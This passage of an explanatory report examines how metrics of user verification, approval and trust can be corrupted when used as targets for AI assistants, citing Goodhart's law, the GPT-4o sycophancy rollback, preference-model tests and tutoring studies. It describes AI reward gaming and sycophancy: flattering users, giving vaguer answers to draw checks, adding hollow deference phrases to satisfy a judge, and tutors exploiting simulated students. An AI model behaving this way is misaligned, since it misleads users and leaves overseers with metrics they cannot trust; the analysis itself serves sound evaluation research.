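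A school might mark students on how often they challenge an assistant, or a company might put correction rates in performance reviews. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) cites Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. A grade or a salary gives people a much stronger reason to raise their score than a ten-second wait does.

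### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways that optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. More than one can occur at once.

Regressional Goodhart happens because a proxy is never a perfect measure, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an assistant on 1,000 conversations each, and users check answers in 10% of conversations with every version. By chance alone, the best-scoring version will have a verification rate of about 11.8%, and the developer may mistake this for an improvement. The same thing happens when a company selects people. If the correlation between checking answers and catching errors is 0.25, employees who are two standard deviations above average in checking will typically be only half a standard deviation above average in catching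 errors.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this form is the easiest to beat, because one can use probability theory to allow for the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that no choice of measure avoids it. These views are compatible, because a developer who retests the winning version on new users will get an unbiased estimate of how good it is but may still have picked the wrong version.

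The damage noise does depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model in which a measure equals the goal plus an error, and shows that normally distributed errors cause only a weak form of the problem. If very large errors are common enough, however, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. For example, in a company of 1,000 people, 980 might check between 0% and 40% of answers, with the more careful ones checking more. The other 20 might type "are you sure?" after almost every answer out of habit, without really checking. The measured checking rate might still be a reasonable guide to care across most of the company, but a prize for the 20 highest rates would go entirely to those 20 people.

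In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. Suppose a user has 20 minutes to check 100 answers, 5 of which are wrong. If she spends two minutes on each of ten randomly chosen answers and catches half the errors in them, she will find 0.25 errors on average. If a manager tells her to check everything, she has 12 seconds per answer and might catch only 3% of errors, or 0.15 on average. Her verification rate has risen tenfold, but she finds fewer errors. A researcher who studied only people who checked between 5% and 15% of answers could correctly conclude that more checking helps within that range, and would have no evidence that the effect reverses beyond it. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than the regressional form because it involves a sharp change in behaviour.

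Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy without changing what made it informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers are usually longer, but selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. Query complexity has the same weakness. People who know a subject can usually ask more precise questions and are better at judging the answers. A button that rewrites a user's question in more technical language would raise the complexity score without improving the user's judgement.

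Teaching people the subject would improve both, but it could make the score less informative. If a course brought everyone to the same level of knowledge, the remaining differences in how they phrased their questions would mostly reflect style. Manheim and Garrabrant make a similar point about a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills, after which the pupils' scores on two tests are less closely related. A weaker correlation therefore doesn't prove that the intervention did harm.

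Adversarial Goodhart involves people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the story, which may not be true, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. An employee whose bonus depends on correcting an assistant could similarly cause errors in order to correct them. Knowing that the assistant tends to invent quotations from obscure books, he might ask for some and then correct each one. All of his corrections would be valid, so grading them would not reveal that he had prompted the errors on purpose.

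Someone other than the person being scored can exploit the measure. If a software company knows that a school district will choose the tutoring program whose users make the most corrections, it could add an obvious spelling mistake to one answer in ten.

### Vague answers that users check more

A developer could harm users by rewarding verification, even if nobody were trying to cheat. Suppose an assistant can give plain or vague answers. Plain answers are right 95% of the time, and users check 10% of them. Vague answers are right 85% of the time, and users check 40% of them. Within each style, users are equally likely to check right and wrong answers, and checking a wrong answer reveals the error half the time. The table shows the results for 100 answers of each kind.

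| | Plain answers | Vague answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 5 | 15 |
| Answers checked | 10 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 0.25 | 3 |
| Share of errors caught | 5% | 20% |
| Errors accepted | 4.75 | 12 |

When answers are vague, users accept about two and a half times as many errors, even though the verification rate quadruples and successful corrections rise twelvefold. A dashboard that showed only verification and corrections would make users look much more independent.

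To see that users are worse off, the developer has to count accepted errors as a share of *all* answers. The hit rate rises from 5% to 20% and overreliance falls from 95% to 80%, but both are percentages of the *wrong* answers, so neither shows that there are now three times as many wrong answers. Measuring corrections more carefully would not reveal the problem, because both figures are already accurate.

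Even if users checked every vague answer, they would still accept more errors (7.5 in 100) than with plain answers and little checking (4.75 in 100). The higher verification rate only shows that users respond sensibly to a worse assistant.

If vagueness didn't reduce accuracy, 5 in 100 answers would be wrong, and with 40 checks users would accept 4 errors instead of 4.75. They would make 30 extra checks to catch 0.75 more errors. At two minutes per check, this would take an hour. If an accepted error causes an hour of extra work, as in the earlier example, the extra checks would save users only 45 minutes of that work.

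An obvious objection is that developers also reward accuracy, which should count against vague answers. Whether it counts enough depends on the weights. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer plus *w* for a check. A plain answer earns 0.95 + 0.10*w* on average, and a vague one earns 0.85 + 0.40*w*. The vague answer earns more if

0.30 × *w* > 0.10,

that is, if a check is worth more than a third of a right answer. A developer who cared a great deal about independence might well choose a weight that high.

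An assistant could get people to check in better ways, such as by attaching a link to the relevant page or saying which step of a calculation is most likely to be wrong. Training on the verification rate might lead to these habits instead of to vagueness, but it would reward whatever produced the most checks, and being vague is easier than finding a good source.

The distortion in this example is a prediction and has not been observed. The closest evidence comes from systems that developers trained or adjusted using other signals, such as user approval, teaching ratings and reported trust.

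### When users' approval is the signal

Approval is easy to collect because many assistants let users rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues compared these ratings with the risk that a conversation would undermine the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

The researchers use the example of a doctor to distinguish disempowerment *potential* from actual disempowerment. A doctor has the potential to disempower patients because they control access to medicines and shape how patients understand their health. Whether this happens depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest. Similarly, an assistant that writes a complete message to someone's ex-partner has the potential to put words in the user's mouth. The researchers counted this as actual disempowerment only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as the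 user sending the message and then saying "it wasn't me". They found actual distortion of actions in only 0.018% of conversations.

The comparison with approval used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds of potential, which concern beliefs, value judgements and actions.

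That result is only weak evidence that users like being disempowered. Someone who asks for a ready-made message will probably be pleased to get one, and if it says what they mean, it does them no harm. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

Among conversations with signs of *actual* disempowerment, approval was still above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had made value judgements or taken actions that weren't truly their own. Sharma and colleagues point out that signs of the latter often include expressions of regret, so low approval is to be expected. But people who have come to believe something false usually don't know it, so approval seems to give little warning of harms that users can't see.

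A developer can turn approval into a training signal by building a preference model, which predicts which response people would prefer. To test whether such a model encourages disempowerment, the researchers wrote 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to elicit disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each. The researchers then took increasingly large samples of these replies and picked the one in each that a preference model scored highest. Choosing the best of a larger sample amounts to optimising harder for the preference model's score.

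Suppose 30% of the replies to a prompt are disempowering. If a preference model's scores don't depend on whether a reply is disempowering, the reply it scores highest out of four will be disempowering 30% of the time. If it always scores disempowering replies below the others, the figure will be 0.8%, the chance that all four are disempowering. The preference model in the test, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, was close to the first case. Optimising for its scores did not substantially change the rate of disempowering replies.

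So although the raw ratings appeared to favor risky conversations, this preference model neither favored them nor corrected for that tendency. The prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the results may not generalize well to ordinary use.

The test also shows how a measure of empowerment could go wrong as a target. Another model judged which replies were disempowering, and it sometimes judged identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained to satisfy this judge might keep making the same decisions for people and just add the phrase.

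GPT-4o became noticeably sycophantic after OpenAI gave user approval more influence over its training. According to OpenAI, the version released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The vague-answer example involves the same weighting problem, but with checks instead of approval.

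OpenAI's standard evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons between responses, and patterns of use. The update was therefore partly tested on the same kind of signal that had helped shape it, and a model that has learned to please users should do well on a test of whether users are pleased. Similarly, if rewarding verification made answers vague, an experiment that measured only the verification rate would not show it.

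The case is limited as evidence because OpenAI had changed several things at once and didn't publish a test of each, so the contribution of the ratings is uncertain. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Rewarding verification would also distort an assistant's behavior in a different direction, by encouraging it to make users doubt it. Rewarding approval encourages an assistant to agree with users, and rewarding successful corrections might do the same, since many assistants already accept wrong corrections.

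### Tutors that learn from teaching scores

Tutoring systems are a closer parallel, because their developers are trying to encourage thinking rather than satisfaction. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors based on language models. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured any later outcome for the learner or the task. Fifteen studies trained a model specifically for tutoring.

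A tutoring model rewarded when students get the right answer can earn the reward by telling them the answer, while one rewarded for good teaching technique may withhold help that students need. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) found signs of both problems when it compared existing models. Two large general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and DeepSeek V3, raised the share of problems students solved by the most, but they often gave away the solution. LearnLM 2.0, a specialised tutor, scored highest for teaching quality and rarely gave solutions away, but it raised students' success rate only a little. The paper suggests that LearnLM may over-penalise giving answers away.

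Either score alone would have misled a developer. However, LearnLM's high score for teaching may not mean that students learned less, because solving a problem with a tutor's help is also a proxy for learning. Only a later test without the tutor could show whether they learned less.

Such tests are slow, so developers look for quicker signals. Adak and colleagues describe a choice between immediate rewards, which are "learnable but gameable", and delayed outcomes, which are closer to learning but noisier. Some developers train tutors on simulated students instead of real ones. This is cheaper, but if the simulated student is easy to exploit, the tutor will earn rewards for the wrong behaviour and nobody may notice. For example, a simulated student that always "understands" after three guiding questions would teach the tutor to ask three questions.

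Training for a teaching style can also make a model less accurate. Adak and colleagues cite a study by Sonkar and colleagues in which training on conversations between students and tutors reduced a model's factual accuracy, reasoning and truthfulness. The training data caused the decline, not a reward for verification. But the study makes it more plausible that, as in one step of the vague-answer example, a change meant to help people think can increase the number of errors they have to catch.

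In a five-month study in high schools by Chung and colleagues, reviewed by Adak and colleagues, a tutoring system used signals from students' interactions to choose the difficulty of their next exercise. These students did better in an unassisted final exam than students who worked through a fixed sequence. Behavioural data can therefore improve learning when it guides what a system does next. The researchers judged success by the exam, so improving the signals alone would not have been enough.

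### Adapting to a user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested another way to use a measure without rewarding it. In their experiments, people worked through 30 questions. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw an AI system's answer and its confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some were members of the public answering science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing patients from a list of symptoms.

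People's trust predicted how they treated the next piece of advice. When the doctors' trust was high and they initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore had the AI explain why its answer might be right when trust was below 5, and why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. They tried this first with a simulated AI, whose accuracy they controlled, and then with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results for the language model.

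| | No adaptation | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Right final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Each group had only 30 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the experiments with the simulated AI gave similar results. Timing seems to have mattered, because explanations that appeared with every answer helped less, and supporting explanations shown this way made the doctors' decisions worse.

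Making people wait ten seconds before their final decision also reduced overreliance when their trust was high. When trust was low, a message saying that the AI was thinking did not make people more willing to accept its advice. These results support adding friction for people who trust an assistant too much, if the system can identify them.

In these experiments, people told the system after every question how much they trusted it. An ordinary assistant would have to infer trust from behaviour, which Srinivasan and Thomason found hard to do. They tried five methods, which used information such as how often the AI had been right in the last five questions. The estimates correlated with reported trust at between 0.25 and 0.51. When the methods were used to identify moments of high or low trust, none had an F1 score above 0.5. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

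An estimator has an F1 score of 0.5 if it misses half of the moments of high trust and half of its alarms are false. If trust is too high for 200 of 1,000 answers, this estimator would impose 200 delays, 100 of them unnecessary, and miss 100 moments when a delay might have helped. These methods could also use a record of which answers were right, which a log analyst usually lacks. The study is therefore good evidence for adapting to what people report, but it doesn't show that a system can do the same by watching what they do.

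The measure did no apparent harm partly because nobody was trying to change it. The trust rating determined when the system stepped in, and the researchers judged the result by the accuracy of people's decisions. If they had rewarded the AI for keeping trust below 8, it could have earned the reward by making more mistakes. In everyday use, people might also learn to manipulate the rating. Someone who noticed that a rating of 9 triggered a ten-second wait could start reporting an 8.

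Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that a developer could weigh overreliance against under-reliance and use the result as the reward when training a system to decide when to intervene. The vague-answer example shows that rewarding a lower rate of overreliance can favour a worse assistant. But that danger arises only if training can change the answers, because a system that controls only the timing of explanations and delays can't increase its reward by being wrong more often.

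### Safeguards and what they miss

Abandoning these metrics would avoid the distortions, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that regulation of overreliance can't work without precise measures of when and where it occurs. A developer can instead limit what a metric influences, compare it with other evidence, test what causes it to change, and keep checking that it still measures what it is meant to.

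The most direct protection is to keep the metric out of training, so that training doesn't reward vague answers. But the developer can still select for vagueness when choosing which version to release. If it builds 32 versions of an assistant and releases the one with the highest verification rate, it is optimising for that rate, just as Sharma and colleagues optimised for a preference model by picking the best of 32 replies. To prevent this, the developer would also have to keep the metric out of release decisions. Neither step would stop employees or students from raising their own scores.

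Pairing the metric with accuracy solves the problem in the vague-answer example, as long as the developer doesn't add the two together. Plain answers would total 105 (10% verification plus 95% accuracy) and vague answers 125 (40% plus 85%), so the less accurate assistant would score higher. A better rule is to reject any version that is less accurate than the current one, whatever its verification rate. The developer could also count accepted errors directly, though this requires grading answers and knowing what users did with them.

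An assistant could meet even a strict accuracy rule while becoming less useful in two ways. It could remain 95% accurate but express so much doubt that users waste time on needless checks. It could also give vaguer answers, which are harder to mark wrong. If a painting dates from 1931, an assistant that says 1929 has made an error, but one that says "around 1930" may get full marks from a lenient grader.

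Another comparison, proposed by Ibrahim and colleagues, plots how often users rely on answers against how often those answers are right. This would reveal users who trust an assistant most where it is least accurate. But vague answers could pass this test, because users check them more and they are wrong more often, so the users would look well calibrated.

Unassisted tests guard against a different failure, in which people challenge an assistant more but learn nothing. But these tests take days or weeks, so a developer may release several versions before the results arrive. They can also become targets. If a developer rewards an AI tutor for exam results, the tutor may drill students on likely questions. Unassisted tests also don't measure how much control people have over their own judgements.

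As another safeguard, the developer can randomise invitations to check answers. The assistant might add "you may want to verify this" to a random tenth of its answers. Since the answers are otherwise alike, any difference in how many errors users accept comes from the invitation and not from vaguer writing or harder questions. The developer can then see whether additional checking helps users.

The effect may be hard to detect. If an invitation raised checking of plain answers from 10% to 40%, accepted errors would fall from 4.75 to 4 per 100 answers. The developer would need to grade about 11,700 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The developer should also exclude invited checks from its verification rate, which would otherwise rise just because the assistant had asked users to check.

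Randomising the invitations doesn't improve the checks. Users may respond to an invitation by typing "are you sure?", or they may come to ignore it, as people ignore frequent warnings. The result also applies only to the frequency tested. Even if invitations on a tenth of answers help, invitations on every answer could lead to the hurried checks in the extremal example.

Finally, a developer can repeat the validation, for instance by giving volunteers exercises with planted errors after each major update. With 300 volunteers each time, the developer would very probably notice if the correlation between checking and catching errors fell from 0.5 to 0.25, but with 50 it probably would not.

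Revalidation has to measure how many errors people accept, as well as how they rank against each other. If every answer became vague, users who checked more would still catch more errors than others, so the correlation could stay the same while everyone accepted more errors. The exercises must also use answers from the current assistant, because testing volunteers on old, plain answers can't reveal that the new ones are vague.

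Revalidation can't prevent harm that happens between tests. OpenAI began withdrawing its GPT-4o update four days after the release started, so a quarterly test would almost certainly have missed it. Changes that a test does detect may also be hard to explain. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations over a year, but they could not tell how much of the increase was due to new models, a different mix of people giving ratings, or users becoming more willing to confide in an assistant.
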